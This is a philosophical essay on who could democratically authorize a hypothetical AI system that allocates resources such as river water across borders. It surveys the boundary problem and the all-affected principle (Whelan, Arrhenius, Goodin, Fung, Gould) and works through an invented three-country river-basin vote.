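# Who could authorize an AI system that allocates resources across borders? The democratic boundary problem

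## What would an AI allocator decide, and what would it mean to authorize it?

Democracy means rule by the people, and most theories of democracy are about how the people should rule: by what kind of vote, with what rights for the losing side, and through which representatives. But first, someone has to determine who belongs to the people. A vote seems unable to settle this, because nobody can hold a vote without a list of voters. Political theorists call this the democratic boundary problem. The philosopher Laura Valentini, in *Who Should Decide?*, states it as the question of who must have a say for a decision to count as democratic. The group with the right to take part is called the demos. When the decision is a vote, the demos is the electorate.

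The democratic boundary problem rarely comes up inside a settled state. It arises when a decision in one place changes life in another, and an AI system that allocated water, energy, food or income across several countries would make such decisions daily. An allocator here means an AI system with standing power to decide who receives which goods or productive resources. No such system exists. Philosophers developed most of the relevant arguments about states and international bodies, and only a few of them have extended those arguments to an AI allocator.

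"Standing power" separates an allocator from an adviser. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* distinguishes theoretical authorities, experts whose advice a layperson may accept or reject, from practical authorities, whose directives give people reasons to act and usually impose duties on them. A model that forecasts rainfall for a water ministry is at most a theoretical authority. It is an allocator if its output is itself the decision and the sluices open accordingly.

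### What an allocator would do

The nearest thing to a job description comes from economics, where scholars have long argued over whether a central body could run an economy without markets. Such a body could set quantities. Fernández Salguero (2026), in *Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning*, examines a simulated planner that does this in an artificial economy of 150 sectors and ten regions. The planner receives an estimate of what people want, with errors in it, and corrects the estimate with local information. It then works out how much each sector must produce. That is more than people consume, because industries use up one another's output. If *x* is the list of total outputs, *d* the list of final demands, and *A* the table showing how much of each input a unit of each output requires, then

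*x* = *Ax* + *d*

In a single-sector example, if generating one unit of electricity uses 0.2 units, delivering 80 units to households requires generating 100. The planner then fits its plan to the available capacity, holds back some reserves, and puts essential sectors first. When there isn't enough for everyone, that priority rule amounts to rationing.

An allocator could also work through prices. The economist Oskar Lange proposed a planning board that would post prices and revise them by trial and error whenever shortages or surpluses appeared. The Soviet mathematician Leonid Kantorovich showed that the problem of making the best use of scarce resources yields a multiplier for each resource, which can serve as its accounting price. A system with power over productive resources also decides on investment, since cement that goes into a dam this year cannot go into housing.

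In the simulation the planner did far better than an artificial market, with an average loss of 0.10 against 0.31 on a score that combines eleven kinds of failure, from unmet essential demand to environmental damage. Fernández Salguero warns against taking this as evidence for planning. The market's firms could not use the production table that the planner relied on, about 40 per cent of the sectors in one representative world had no firm, and the code fixed the planner's rights violations at zero. The last flaw matters most for authorization, because a score built that way leaves out the complaint that people never agreed to the planner.

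Koster, Pîslar and colleagues (2024), in *Using deep reinforcement learning to promote sustainable human behaviour*, tested a small-scale AI allocator on real people in a laboratory game. The AI "social planner", trained at Google DeepMind, divided money from a common pool among four players. Each player chose how much to return and kept the rest. The returned money grew, so the pool could last if players returned enough. Under equal shares, most groups emptied the pool, and only 5 per cent of games reached the last round with everyone still playing. Shares in proportion to past returns kept 60 per cent of games going, but never with all four players, because those who received little had little to return and dropped out of the game. The trained planner temporarily gave less to players who held back, and adjusted its generosity to the size of the pool. It kept 65 per cent of games going to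 the end, and more than half of those still had all four players. The players' total takings were about 150 per cent higher than under proportional shares.

The planner issued no commands. *Exploring cooperation mechanisms via deep reinforcement learning in network common-pool resource games*, a 2026 paper on a related game, emphasizes that its own planner has no control over what individuals do and can influence them only through what it gives them. In the DeepMind game, the researchers chose the aim and trained the system to maximize the money that players took home. In earlier work they had trained a planner to maximize players' votes for its policy instead. Both aims are defensible, and people had to choose each one before training could start.

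For an allocator, that choice belongs in the mandate, the terms of authorization that set what the allocator may decide, for whom, with what aims and for how long. The aims are likely to cause the most trouble. *Alignment of a Total Automation Economy* (2026) holds that an economy run by AI should provide what people want, as indicated by what they buy. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) objects that markets follow people's ability to pay, which is often highly unequal, and suggests that artificial general intelligence could let societies allocate by need. In a dry summer, the first aim could send water to a golf resort and the second to a village without a well, and more computing power would not settle which aim is right.

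### How its decisions cross borders

An allocator could affect people in other countries with far less power than it would need to run the world. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, describe the extreme case, which they call a singleton, in which a single decision-making agency at the top of the world order effectively controls such things as taxation and territory.

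An allocator may assign goods to people abroad, or refuse them, as governments already do when they divide a river or a fishing ground by treaty formula. It may also affect foreigners without assigning them anything, by using up what they need. If two countries draw on the same aquifer, a plan that irrigates the first country's fields can empty the second country's wells. Tallberg, Erman and colleagues (2023) observe in *The Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that the side effects of AI in general do not follow national borders, and they give this as one reason to regulate it internationally.

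Dependence takes longer to develop. Suppose a neighbouring country buys cheap power from the allocator's grid, closes its own plants and moves its industry to suit the new supply. After ten years, a change in the allocator's plan could shut its factories, and its government would know this in every other negotiation. The political philosopher Philip Pettit holds that one party dominates another if it can interfere arbitrarily, even if it never does. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026) applies that test to AI and concludes that even a perfectly benevolent superintelligent governor would dominate citizens who had no effective way to contest its decisions. A dependent country would be in much the same position, with the added difficulty that its people are not the allocator's citizens.

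### Authorization, consent and good results

Even if an allocator served people well, they could still ask where it got the right to decide. Three ideas are easily confused here. Authorization is an act by which a group gives an agent or institution the right to decide on its behalf. Consent is one person's own agreement to that arrangement. Justification by good results requires neither, only that people do better with the allocator than they would without it.

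Authorization, consent and good results can each occur without the other two, as an invented case shows. A thousand farmers share a reservoir. Suppose the town council uses its legal power to put an allocator in charge for five years without asking the farmers, and the allocator's forecasts are so poor that half the crop fails. That allocator is authorized, but it has neither the farmers' consent nor good results. Now suppose the council makes no decision, but every farmer signs a separate contract letting the allocator manage their own share of the water, and the harvest is just as bad. Every farmer has consented, but nobody has acted for the town, so the allocator has no right to touch the common reserve or bind a newcomer. Finally, suppose an engineer quietly connects the allocator to the sluice gates during a drought and saves the crop. The results are excellent, but no one authorized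 the allocator or consented to it.

Philosophers disagree about whether good results can substitute for the other two. Simmons (2012), in *Justification and Legitimacy*, criticizes other philosophers for treating showing that a state is justified and showing that it is legitimate as the same task. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010) explains that, on his view, a state is justified if having it is morally better than having no state, but only its citizens' actual consent gives it the power to create a duty to obey. By that standard, the farmers may be grateful for the engineer's allocator but have no duty to obey it if they haven't consented to it.

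Joseph Raz takes nearly the opposite view. He argues that an authority is legitimate if people comply better with the reasons they already have by following its directives than by trying to follow those reasons directly. Every farmer has reason not to drain the reservoir, so if the allocator's quotas prevent that better than each farmer's own guesswork, Raz's test tends to support the allocator's authority. David Estlund warns against the "expert/boss fallacy", the mistake of thinking that knowing better is enough to confer a right to rule, and Rost applies this warning to AI. A dietician may know exactly what a patient should eat, but that doesn't give the dietician the right to control the patient's meals. Rost also sees a problem with Raz's test. It requires people to be able to judge the authority's record, and they may be unable to do that for a system far more capable than they are.

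Compensating people for a risk does not give them a say in it either. Bostrom and colleagues imagine a girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of artificial intelligence but bears her share of the risk from building a superintelligent machine. Fairness, they argue, requires that she also receive a share of the benefits. She could receive that share for life without ever having had a say. Tallberg and colleagues separate these issues by dividing democracy into access to power, where those affected should have a say, and the exercise of power, where decisions should be effective and accountable.

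Consent theories also face an objection from David Hume, who pointed out in the eighteenth century that hardly any state has ever had everyone's consent and that most began in violence. No large vote will be unanimous, so a theory of authorization must explain why a decision binds the people who voted against it. John Locke argued that anyone who joins a political community thereby agrees to go along with its majority. More recent democratic theory appeals to fairness. People who must share a water system but disagree about how to run it cannot all have their way. A vote in which each counts equally is fair to all of them, and anyone who defies the result claims more say than everyone else. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on authority presents this as a reason to obey even a decision one thinks is mistaken, within limits that protect basic liberties.

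Both answers explain why a majority binds its own minority. Locke's applies to people who have joined the political community, and the argument from fairness rests on what members of an assembly owe one another. Neither explains why a people should decide how much water a nonmember across the border gets.

Authorizing an allocator also raises the question of how to take the power back. Thomas Hobbes imagined people authorizing a sovereign by covenant, after which they could not question its legitimacy so long as it protected them. Democracies delegate decisions to central banks and regulators, but Rost notes that this works because the legislature or the electorate can monitor the agent, judge its performance and revoke the delegation. An allocator's mandate would need an end date and someone with the practical ability to enforce it. Foreigners whose economies had come to depend on the allocator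 would have a large interest in who could enforce that end date.

### The river-basin case

Suppose three countries share a river. A has 50 million voters, B has 30 million and C has 20 million. A and B set up an allocator to manage the river, and it also decides how much water C receives and when. Voters in all three countries vote yes or no on the allocator under the terms of its mandate. Everyone votes, and every ballot is valid. A and B's agreement gives C's ballots no weight, but suppose someone counts them anyway.

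| Millions of voters | Yes | No | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country A | 26 | 24 | 50 |
| Country B | 18 | 12 | 30 |
| **A and B together** | **44** | **36** | **80** |
| Country C | 2 | 18 | 20 |
| **All three** | **46** | **54** | **100** |

The allocator wins by 44 million votes to 36 million if the electorate is A and B, but loses by 46 million to 54 million if it is the whole basin. Adding C reverses the result without any voter changing sides. The yes side leads by 2 million in A and 6 million in B, but C votes no by a margin of 16 million, twice that combined lead.

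The 36 million people who voted no in A and B did not consent, but they lost a vote among their own fellow citizens, and both Locke's account and the argument from fairness give some reason to think that vote binds them. The 18 million who voted no in C did not consent either, and they won their country's vote by nine to one, yet the allocator still governs their water. C's 2 million yes voters consented individually, although their country authorized nothing. If the allocator would also raise harvests in all three countries, the case for it on results would be stronger, but no figure in the table would change.

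A roughly similar dispute arose on the Nile in October 2024, when a water-sharing agreement came into force. ABC News' *Nile basin nations say water-sharing accord has come into force* reported that Ethiopia, Uganda, Rwanda, Burundi and Tanzania were among the countries that had ratified it, that South Sudan had joined, and that Egypt and Sudan had declined to sign. The Nile Basin Initiative (2024), the partnership of states behind the agreement, said that the new river commission would manage the Nile's resources "for the benefit of all". Egypt and Sudan replied that a commission of six states could not be considered representative of the whole basin, according to The North Africa Post's *Nile River accord enters into force despite Egypt, Sudan objection*. The Initiative was talking about the commission's results, while Egypt and Sudan were objecting to its authorization. The parallel is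 loose, because the dispute was between governments rather than electorates, and the commission is a framework for cooperation among states, according to the summary in UNEP's *Agreement on the Nile River Basin Cooperative Framework*.

The river-basin ballots raise the questions of whose consent counts and whether national votes can authorize global allocation. C's voters may belong in the count because the allocator affects them, or because it subjects them to its decisions. Valentini names these as the leading answers to the boundary problem, ahead of a third that gives the say to people with national, social or cultural ties. A and B each approved the allocator by a majority of its own people, but it remains to be shown that two such votes, or any number of them, give anyone the right to decide how much water reaches C.

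## Why can the people not settle by vote who the people are?

A vote on whether C's voters should count requires a prior decision about who may vote in it. Suppose only A and B vote, and people choose according to whether they want the allocator. The 44 million who want it have reason to keep C out, because C's voters would defeat it, and the 36 million who oppose it have reason to let C in, so C stays out. If the whole basin votes, by the same reasoning 46 million vote to keep C out and 54 million to let it in, so C is in. Each electorate has voted to keep its own membership, and a further vote on which electorate should decide would give the same two results.

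A vote on the allocator needs an electorate, E1. Choosing E1 by vote requires another electorate, E2, and choosing E2 by vote requires a third, E3. If this chain never ends, no vote ever takes place. It may also loop, as when the voters of A and B approve themselves as the electorate. Otherwise it stops at a group that somebody picked without a vote, by treaty, custom or force. In *Reconceiving the democratic boundary problem* (2020), the political philosopher David Miller observes that a democracy with boundaries apparently cannot be "democratic all the way down".

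*The Democratic Boundary Problem Reconsidered* (Arrhenius 2018) gives a real example, the Good Friday Agreement on Northern Ireland. Voters in Northern Ireland and the Republic of Ireland approved it by referendum, while the British government acted for the people of Great Britain. An old-style Unionist would have preferred a vote of the whole United Kingdom, or perhaps of Northern Ireland alone. An Irish nationalist would call those boundaries a kind of international gerrymandering. Both could be dedicated democrats, and another referendum would not settle their disagreement, because they disagree about who should vote in it.

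### From Jennings to Whelan

The British lawyer Ivor Jennings gave the best-known statement of the problem in 1956, when he wrote that "the people cannot decide until someone decides who are the people". He was criticizing Woodrow Wilson's doctrine that peoples should determine their own government, which he thought sounded reasonable but was in fact ridiculous. Wilson's own Secretary of State had a similar worry and asked whether the president meant a race, a territorial area or a community.

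The peacemakers after the First World War had to decide who counted as a people, and *Wilsonian Self-Determination and the Versailles Settlement* (Whelan, 1994) describes how unevenly they did so. In Schleswig, between Germany and Denmark, the inhabitants voted in small units, and officials then drew a border that followed the results. The Czechs received a state that included many border areas where Germans were the majority. Because of where lines had been drawn before anyone was consulted, Germans in Schleswig were treated as a people with a choice, while Germans in Czechoslovakia were treated as a minority with some protections.

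In 1970 the political scientist Robert Dahl complained that the great philosophers of democracy had almost totally neglected the question of how to decide who the people are. Arrhenius finds the same gap in two twentieth-century definitions. Joseph Schumpeter defined democracy as a competition for the people's vote, without saying who the people are. Alf Ross considered a system more democratic when a larger share of the people were allowed to vote, which assumes that the people have already been defined. By Ross's measure, a referendum open to every adult in A and B would be fully democratic, even if it left out C.

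The political theorist Frederick Whelan named the boundary problem in 1983. He argued that democracy is a method by which a group makes decisions, so it cannot settle the prior question of who is in the group, and democratic theory cannot by itself resolve disputes over boundaries. Whelan hoped the problem would moderate "the sometimes excessive claims" made by admirers of democracy, who present it as the only foundation of legitimate government. Dahl agreed in 1989 that democratic ideas give no definitive answer to the question of who belongs to the group.

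Appealing to nationhood does not obviously help. Arash Abizadeh's *On the Demos and Its Kin* (2012) argues that cultural nationalism has the same difficulty as democratic theory. Each justifies power by referring to the people who live under it, and such a theory cannot explain both why the power is legitimate and where the people's boundaries lie.

### Can a principle replace the first vote?

Instead of voting on the electorate, one could adopt a rule, such as giving a say to everyone the decision affects. Whelan thought this raised the same problem again, because someone would have to decide who is affected. If democracy requires that decision to be democratic too, the affected people would have to make it before anyone knew who they were. He called the proposal a logical impossibility as well as a procedural one.

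The outcome of the vote creates another circle, which Arrhenius credits to an earlier paper by Miller. Arrhenius illustrates it with two groups and invented numbers, which fit the river if A and B are one group and C is the other. Under plan 1, A and B gain 10 units and C loses 10. Under plan 2, A and B gain 5 and nothing changes for C. If A and B choose plan 1, C is affected and should have had a vote, but if they choose plan 2, C is unaffected and had no claim to one. Who is affected depends on what the voters decide, which depends on who the voters are, so nobody can draw up the electoral roll until the result is known.

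The usual solution is to compare the options with each other instead of comparing the result with the present. C would be 10 units worse off under plan 1 than under plan 2. This is true whichever plan wins, and anyone with a decent forecast can know it before the vote. A similar change helps a rule that gives a say to everyone a decision binds. The rule can include everyone who would be bound if the measure passed.

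Miller anticipated something like this and thought it would include far too many people. If everyone who might be affected gets a say, the electorate grows each time somebody thinks of another possibility, and only a vote of all humanity is sure to leave nobody out. Arrhenius replies that only people with something at stake in the actual choice should count. Alternatively, a person's influence could match the probability that their interests are at stake, which for most people and most decisions would be close to zero.

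I find the repair convincing as logic, but it relies on a fixed list of options.

If A and B are choosing between two irrigation schedules that don't affect C's water, C has no stake in the decision. If they also consider a dam that would affect C's water, C does have a stake. Whoever writes the ballot question therefore has considerable power over who is entitled to vote on it.

### Democracy as an ideal and as a method

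In his main reply to Whelan, first set out in *The Boundary Problem in Democratic Theory* (2004), Arrhenius distinguishes between an ideal and a decision method. An ideal is the ultimate goal, and a decision method is a procedure for reaching it. Utilitarians, for example, hold that people should maximize well-being. Nobody can calculate how every action will affect everyone, so a utilitarian who tried would often choose badly and would do better to follow rules of thumb such as keeping promises. This is a good argument against using calculation as a method, but not against maximizing well-being as an ideal.

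Democracy can be understood as a method or as an ideal. If it is a method, the ideal that led people to adopt voting should also determine who votes. A utilitarian, for example, would pick the electorate that leaves people best off. If democracy is itself an ideal, as Arrhenius prefers, it concerns the fair distribution of power and can include a principle about who should have that power. On this view, Whelan begs the question when he assumes that only a prior democratic decision could determine who is affected, when that is a matter for theory and evidence. Arrhenius points out that, similarly, no utilitarian thinks the utilitarian principle should determine what well-being is.

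This refutes the charge of logical impossibility. Someone with a sound principle and a good model of the river could conclude, without a vote, that C belongs in the electorate. They could also use the principle to rank electorates when they cannot identify a perfect one, much as we can recognize a tall person without measuring their height exactly.

But being right about who should vote does not give anyone the authority to draw up the list. To infer that it does would repeat Estlund's expert/boss fallacy. Suppose A's government accepts the principle but disputes the forecast, or agrees that C will lose water but denies that the loss is large enough to count. Somebody has to rule on this, and the ideal does not determine who. Arrhenius concedes in a footnote that reasonable people will disagree about which effects matter, and considers holding a vote on it. He thinks that vote should include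 everyone, which is impossible in practice and can only be an ideal to approximate.

### Does the regress end with everyone?

In 2004 Arrhenius wrote that Whelan's regress has "an obvious end: when everybody is included". By 2018 he had changed his mind, and he credited the philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz with pressing him on the point. Nothing guarantees that each step of the regress brings in more people. The electorate of A and B, for example, stays at 80 million however many times they vote on it, and it could even shrink if they handed the choice to a committee of landowners.

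One could instead start with everyone, as proposals for a world electorate do, so that no outsiders could complain of exclusion. But no vote would have chosen that electorate either. It would rest on the principle that every person's say matters, which may well be correct but has to be defended by argument. If an argument can stop the regress, an argument for a smaller electorate could stop it too.

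### Living without a solution

Some theorists accept that the regress has no solution and disagree about what to do next. Miller describes the conservative response of keeping the states we have, since any new boundary would be as arbitrary as the old one. He objects that people have sometimes redrawn boundaries in ways that made democracy work better. Arrhenius imagines the United States holding a referendum on whether to test nuclear weapons over Nevada, where the fallout would harm Americans, or beside the Mexican border, where the wind would carry it to Mexicans. If existing states are always the right electorates, there is no democratic objection to a vote for the border.

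The political theorist Sofia Näsström agrees that a people cannot vote itself into existence, but she insists that creating a people requires legitimacy, just as creating a government does. She sees this gap in legitimacy as productive because a boundary that nobody can finally justify remains open to challenge by those it excludes. The history of the franchise fits this view quite well. Miller worries that democracy also needs a fairly stable electorate that can make coherent decisions over time. For example, a river authority halfway through building a dam could struggle to finish it if its electorate kept changing.

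Beckman, Maltais and Hultin Rosenberg (2019), in *The Demos and Its Critics*, raise what seems to me the more serious difficulty.

They argue that anyone who accepts the paradox can no longer criticize common ideas about who has standing to take part. In the river-basin case, if no electorate can be legitimate, then leaving C out is no worse than including it, and C has no grounds for complaint. Näsström's open challenge requires some standard by which a challenger can be right.

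*Democratic Theory, the Boundary Problem, and Global Reform* (2017) calls the boundary problem "an analytical distraction" for anyone thinking about global reform, and disputes the urgency Robert Goodin gives it when he writes that "until we have an electorate we cannot have an election". Every theory relies on some assumptions it does not derive. John Rawls's theory of justice assumes that governments must treat citizens with equal respect, and few readers think it incomplete for that reason. We also don't need a theory of the demos to know that a racist franchise is wrong. And the needs of the world's poor give rich countries strong reasons to admit them, whatever the right electorate turns out to be.

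The objection is strong in the river case. If the allocator empties C's wells, the wrong is that people have no water, and we can see this without solving the boundary problem. This settles what A and B owe C, but it leaves open who may decide when the claims are closer, such as when C's farmers want water in June, B's want it in July, and basic morality could permit either schedule.

### The first electorate of an allocator

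None of these works is about an AI allocator, but founding one would set off the same regress. Before anyone in A or B could vote, negotiators would have to draft a mandate that settles which stretches of the river the allocator controls, which options appear on the ballot, what majority is required and who may vote. The negotiators would therefore choose the first electorate themselves. Even if their draft gave C's 20 million voters a full say, those voters would not have appointed the people who wrote it.

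A good hydrological model could trace who gains and who loses under each schedule, and Arrhenius's view that who should vote is partly a question of evidence gives some reason to use one. The drafters would still have to decide whether a lost fishing season or a growing dependence on the allocator's decisions counts as a loss, and how large a loss entitles someone to vote. If the allocator itself drew up the list of voters, its authority would be circular, because it would have selected the people who authorized it.

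A list of voters that was not itself chosen by vote need not undermine the decisions that follow. People in Schleswig generally accepted the border that resulted from the vote there, although the voting units had not been chosen by vote. A mandate could require its drafters to publish their reasons for the list of voters, let anyone left off it appeal to a body that A and B do not control, and require another vote with a corrected list after a fixed term. A and B could also invite C to help write the first draft, but they would then have to decide who speaks for C.

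## Should everyone the allocator affects have a say?

C's voters can complain that the allocator changes how much water they get and that A and B never asked them. The complaint rests on the all-affected principle, which holds that everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a say in it. Archon Fung (2013), in *The Principle of Affected Interests*, calls this perhaps the most basic of democratic intuitions. The principle is hard to apply because large decisions affect nearly everyone a little. Angell and Huseby (2020) point out in *The All Affected Principle* that a complete version has to settle which interests count and whether the effect on them must be actual, probable or only possible.

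### Roman guardians and American elections

Writers on the principle often trace it to the Latin maxim *quod omnes tangit ab omnibus approbari debet*, or "what touches all should be approved by all." It comes from a law in the emperor Justinian's code that required all the guardians to be summoned when a child or disabled person had several (Liberty Fund 2015). Medieval writers later used the maxim to argue that representatives in early parliaments could bind the people they represented. The Roman rule protected each guardian's part in the decision but gave no part to the ward, who had the most to lose. In that sense, the maxim would only require A and B to agree with each other about C's water.

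The modern principle owes most to Robert Dahl, who wrote in 1970 that everyone a government's decisions affect should have the right to take part in that government. According to Fung and Gray (2024) in *The All-Affected Principle*, Dahl thought this was very likely the best general principle of inclusion anyone would find, but he soon saw problems with it. Three people in one city might have the same interest in its schools but quite different interests in its zoning. Should all three vote on schools and only one of them on zoning? A friend in Latin America also told Dahl, half seriously, that his people should take part in US elections because the results affected his country so much. Dahl told his readers not to dismiss the joke as absurd.

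### Actually, probably or possibly affected

The political theorist Robert Goodin (2007), in *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives*, followed the principle to the conclusion that had troubled Dahl. He assumed that public legislatures make the decisions and that people influence those decisions by voting, which left the question of who should have a vote.

He first considers giving votes to the people a decision actually affects. This is circular, as Arrhenius illustrated with his two plans, because nobody can draw up the electoral roll until the vote is over.

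Who a decision will probably affect depends on who votes and on what the ballot offers, so a forecast cannot settle who should get a vote. Suppose the ballot in A and B offers one schedule that leaves C's water alone and another that takes a fifth of it, and polls put the harsher schedule's chance of winning at 5 per cent. C will probably be unaffected, so on this basis its people would get no vote. But if the drafters had offered only schedules that take water from C, harm to C would have been certain. And if C's people could vote, the harsher schedule would be even less likely to win, which would weaken their claim to a vote.

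The remaining option is to give a say to everyone a decision could possibly affect. Goodin counts anyone affected by any possible outcome, including outcomes the ballot could have offered but didn't, because someone also had to decide what to put on the ballot. Fung quotes Goodin's conclusion that the principle means "giving virtually everyone everywhere a vote on virtually everything decided anywhere".

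Goodin also argues that letting in too many people does little harm. He supposes that voters with nothing at stake will vote at random, and that in large numbers they will split about evenly. If a billion outsiders voted at random on the river allocator, the gap between the two sides would typically be some tens of thousands of votes, too few to change the result in the basin, which rejected the allocator by 8 million. But people with nothing at stake still have allies and prejudices, so they may not vote at random. If the same billion favoured the allocator by 51 per cent to 49, their majority of 20 million would overturn the basin's verdict.

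Fung thinks Goodin gives up on actual effects too quickly. He imagines two neighbouring towns, each of which governs itself and makes no decisions that affect the other. Moving the border a few blocks would change both the voters and the decisions, but this is no reason to reject the present border, because everyone a decision affects already has a say in it. If the first town starts building power plants that send toxins into the second, the second town's residents gain a claim to influence those decisions and should be included in making them. On this view, the principle is a standard for correcting boundaries over time and doesn't have to produce one permanent list of who is included.

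This answers the charge of incoherence, but the correction may come late. A town can shut down a power plant that harms its neighbours. But if A and B let the allocator commit the river to a new dam and C gets a say only after the reservoir has filled, the river will already have changed. For decisions that are hard to reverse, possible effects have to count for something, even if they can't count for as much as Goodin's argument requires.

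### Nearness as a stand-in for affected interests

If the principle reaches so far, it seems odd that electorates have nearly always been groups of neighbours. Goodin explains this in "Proximity Principle, Adieu", an essay in Fung and Gray's *Subjection, Interaction, Power, and Domination* (2024). He argues that people who live near one another usually deal with each other more often, on more matters, more deeply and with more certainty than people who live far apart. What each does matters to the others, so they have reason to decide some things together. Standing rules also take less effort than bargaining afresh over every dispute.

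Both reasons depend on how much people deal with each other, and distance matters only because it used to be a good guide to that. Goodin's example is Japan just before Commodore Perry arrived, which he imagines as a closed country whose decisions affected nobody abroad. An electorate of neighbours would have included everyone affected. Goodin describes electorates of neighbours as "just a way of enfranchising All Affected Interests" in an earlier version of the essay, included in Bowman (2022), *Studies on the boundary problem in democratic theory*. States now wage wars, sell farm surpluses and write laws that affect people far away, so he thinks the same reasons favour giving those people a vote.

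For example, a farmer in C, 900 kilometres downstream of A's sluices, may depend on them every day for drinking water, crops and electricity. Someone ten kilometres from the sluices, but on the other side of the watershed, may hardly notice them. By each of Goodin's four measures, the farmer has the better claim to vote on how the sluices run.

Goodin would leave local matters to local voters and add a higher tier of government, with limited powers, in which everyone a state affects beyond its borders has a vote. Each person would have one vote for representatives who handle many issues. Someone with little at stake in fisheries may have a lot at stake in trade, so the differences would roughly balance over time. He admits that this may fail for a single-purpose body such as a water board, where the same people may always have the most to lose. An allocator with power over a single river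 would be such a body. The imbalance is one reason some theorists would give more votes to people with more at stake.

### What one person gets, another goes without

Suppose the river carries 100 units of water in a dry year. The allocator gives 45 to A, 30 to B and 15 to C, and leaves 10 in the channel for fish and the estuary. To give A 5 more units, it must take them from B, C or the channel. An ordinary law, by contrast, often has no losers abroad. If A lowers its speed limit, C's people are no worse off, and if they were, someone would have to trace how.

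So the allocator affects people who receive nothing as well as those who receive water. The village that would have had those 5 units under another schedule has as much reason to care about the choice as the village that got them. It may have more, if the units watered a second crop in A and would have filled household taps in C. The allocator also affects people through what the water produces. If it moves water from wheat to cotton, bread may cost more in cities outside the basin that buy the basin's grain.

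This can happen even when the aim is to help. Fung and Gray's introduction describes a case that Emma Saunders-Hastings and Rob Reich discuss, in which the Gates Foundation put some $100 million into AIDS treatment and care in Botswana. Deaths from AIDS fell significantly, but infant mortality rose and maternal mortality spiked. Some people blame the foundation's much higher pay, which they say drew doctors and other health workers away from primary care. If they are right, the money affected even mothers who never went to an AIDS clinic.

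The principle does seem stronger here than for most laws. An ordinary law's effects on outsiders are often side effects that people can dispute. When an allocator divides a fixed quantity, its records show who got what, and subtracting that from the total gives how much was left for everyone else. Scarcity also limits the power of whoever writes the ballot. Drafters can leave a new dam off the ballot, but sending C more of the water that is already flowing remains possible even if they omit it, because the same 100 units can still be divided differently.

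The trade-off isn't always exact. Some of the water that irrigates A's fields drains back into the river and reaches C later, and a good allocator might time its releases so that everyone gets more. C would still have an interest in how the three countries share the gain.

Yet the argument from scarcity may give too many people a say, because anyone who gives something scarce to one person withholds it from everyone else. Parents who feed their children use food that could have gone to a hungry child elsewhere, but nobody concludes that the hungry child's parents should have a say in how the family uses its food. Scarcity means that people who go without are affected, but it takes a further argument to show that this entitles them to a say.

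### The rejected suitors

Robert Nozick pressed this objection with a case about marriage. Four men propose to the same woman. Her choice deeply affects the four men and anyone else who hopes to marry one of them, but nobody thinks she and the men should vote on whom she marries. The case resembles allocation because at most one suitor can succeed.

Fung answers by limiting the principle to organizations, which he defines as bodies that collectively control resources, pursue purposes and make decisions with fairly consistent effects over time. A woman choosing a husband is not an organization, so her suitors have no claim to a vote. An allocator and the authority that runs it would probably count as one, so C keeps its claim. But this restriction alone doesn't explain why organizations should owe people a say when individuals don't.

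Mark Warren argues in his chapter in Fung and Gray that the purpose of democracy is to support everyone's equal interests in developing their own capacities and in governing their own lives together with others. Letting the suitors vote would impose one of life's essential choices on the woman, and so would violate the equal worth that gives people a claim to vote. Nozick extended his point to states, as if a country's decisions belonged to it in the way a marriage belongs to the couple. Warren replies that the basic moral units in a democracy are individuals. States matter because of what they provide for individuals, and they have no private life to protect.

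Warren's reply works well for a river that crosses three countries, since A can't plausibly claim that the whole flow is as much its own business as a woman's marriage is hers. It works less well for some other goods. Suppose A's people pay for solar panels and ask an allocator to divide the electricity among A's own towns. The decision affects people in C in the sense that they would have liked some of the electricity, but they look more like the suitors than like people whose river has run dry. They would have a better claim if C had closed its own power stations because A promised to supply it. So C's right to a say depends partly on who had a claim to the good before the allocator began to divide it, and the all-affected principle doesn't settle who had that claim.

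Laura Valentini draws a related conclusion from the Brexit referendum. It greatly affected her, but she could not vote because she was not a citizen. According to Fung and Gray, she believes that being affected did not by itself entitle her to influence, but that she was owed some because the vote would change the cooperative arrangements that sustain the United Kingdom, to which she had contributed. In the river case, this reasoning would favour people in C who maintain the lower channel or share flood data. It would do less for a poor village that only draws water, although that village may have the most to lose.

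Giving people a say may also be a poor way to protect what they need. Fung and Gray report Anna Stilz's objection that affected minorities can lack the votes to defend their interests. If 55 million of the 80 million voters in A and B supported the allocator, it would win a vote of the whole basin even if everyone in C voted against it. C might then do better with a guaranteed minimum flow than with 20 million votes, though someone would still have to set the minimum.

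### Which effects are serious enough?

Most defenders of the principle now accept that trivial effects shouldn't count. Fung's version gives people influence over an organization if and only if its decisions regularly or deeply affect their important interests. A small loss that recurs every summer can qualify, as can a single catastrophic loss, but a slight change in the price of pasta does not.

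The philosopher Carol Gould sets a higher threshold. In her chapter in Fung and Gray (2024), *Taming Economic Power*, she would give outsiders a right of "democratic input" when a decision seriously affects their ability to fulfil their basic human rights. Decision-makers would have to hear from these people, not just imagine what they would want. Input may mean speaking in a forum where others make the decisions, or having full rights to participate, especially where outsiders stand to be more affected than the people deciding.

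Neither Fung nor Gould writes about AI allocators. The table applies their tests to one, with Fung's in the middle column and Gould's in the last.

| Person | Possibly affected | Regularly or deeply affected | Basic human rights at stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Villager in C whose only drinking water is the river | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Prosperous farmer in C who loses a tenth of her crop every year | Yes | Yes | Probably not |
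| Family outside the basin that spends half its income on bread made from the basin's grain | Yes | Yes, if the allocator often moves the price or moves it sharply | Yes, if they can no longer afford to eat |
| Shopper abroad who pays slightly more for pasta | Yes | No | No |

The farmer is the hardest case. Gould's test excludes her if she can still live decently, even though she may lose more money each year than anyone else in the table. Fung's test includes her, but somebody must decide how regular or how deep an effect has to be, and that threshold will determine whether the bread-buying family and the pasta shopper are included. Gould's test is easier to defend and probably easier to apply, since people already argue over lists of human rights. But it is less suited to an allocator that would ordinarily decide between two farmers, neither of whom will go hungry.

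Gould also denies that the all-affected principle can justify democracy by itself. She bases equal votes on common activities, arguing that people who belong to an institution with shared goals should have equal rights to decide its direction. The all-affected principle then protects outsiders. In the river case, A and B set up the allocator together, so their citizens would be its members, while C's people could begin as outsiders with a right to input. Because the river matters so much to them, they might get more than input, but C would have to argue for the vote that A and B's citizens have automatically.

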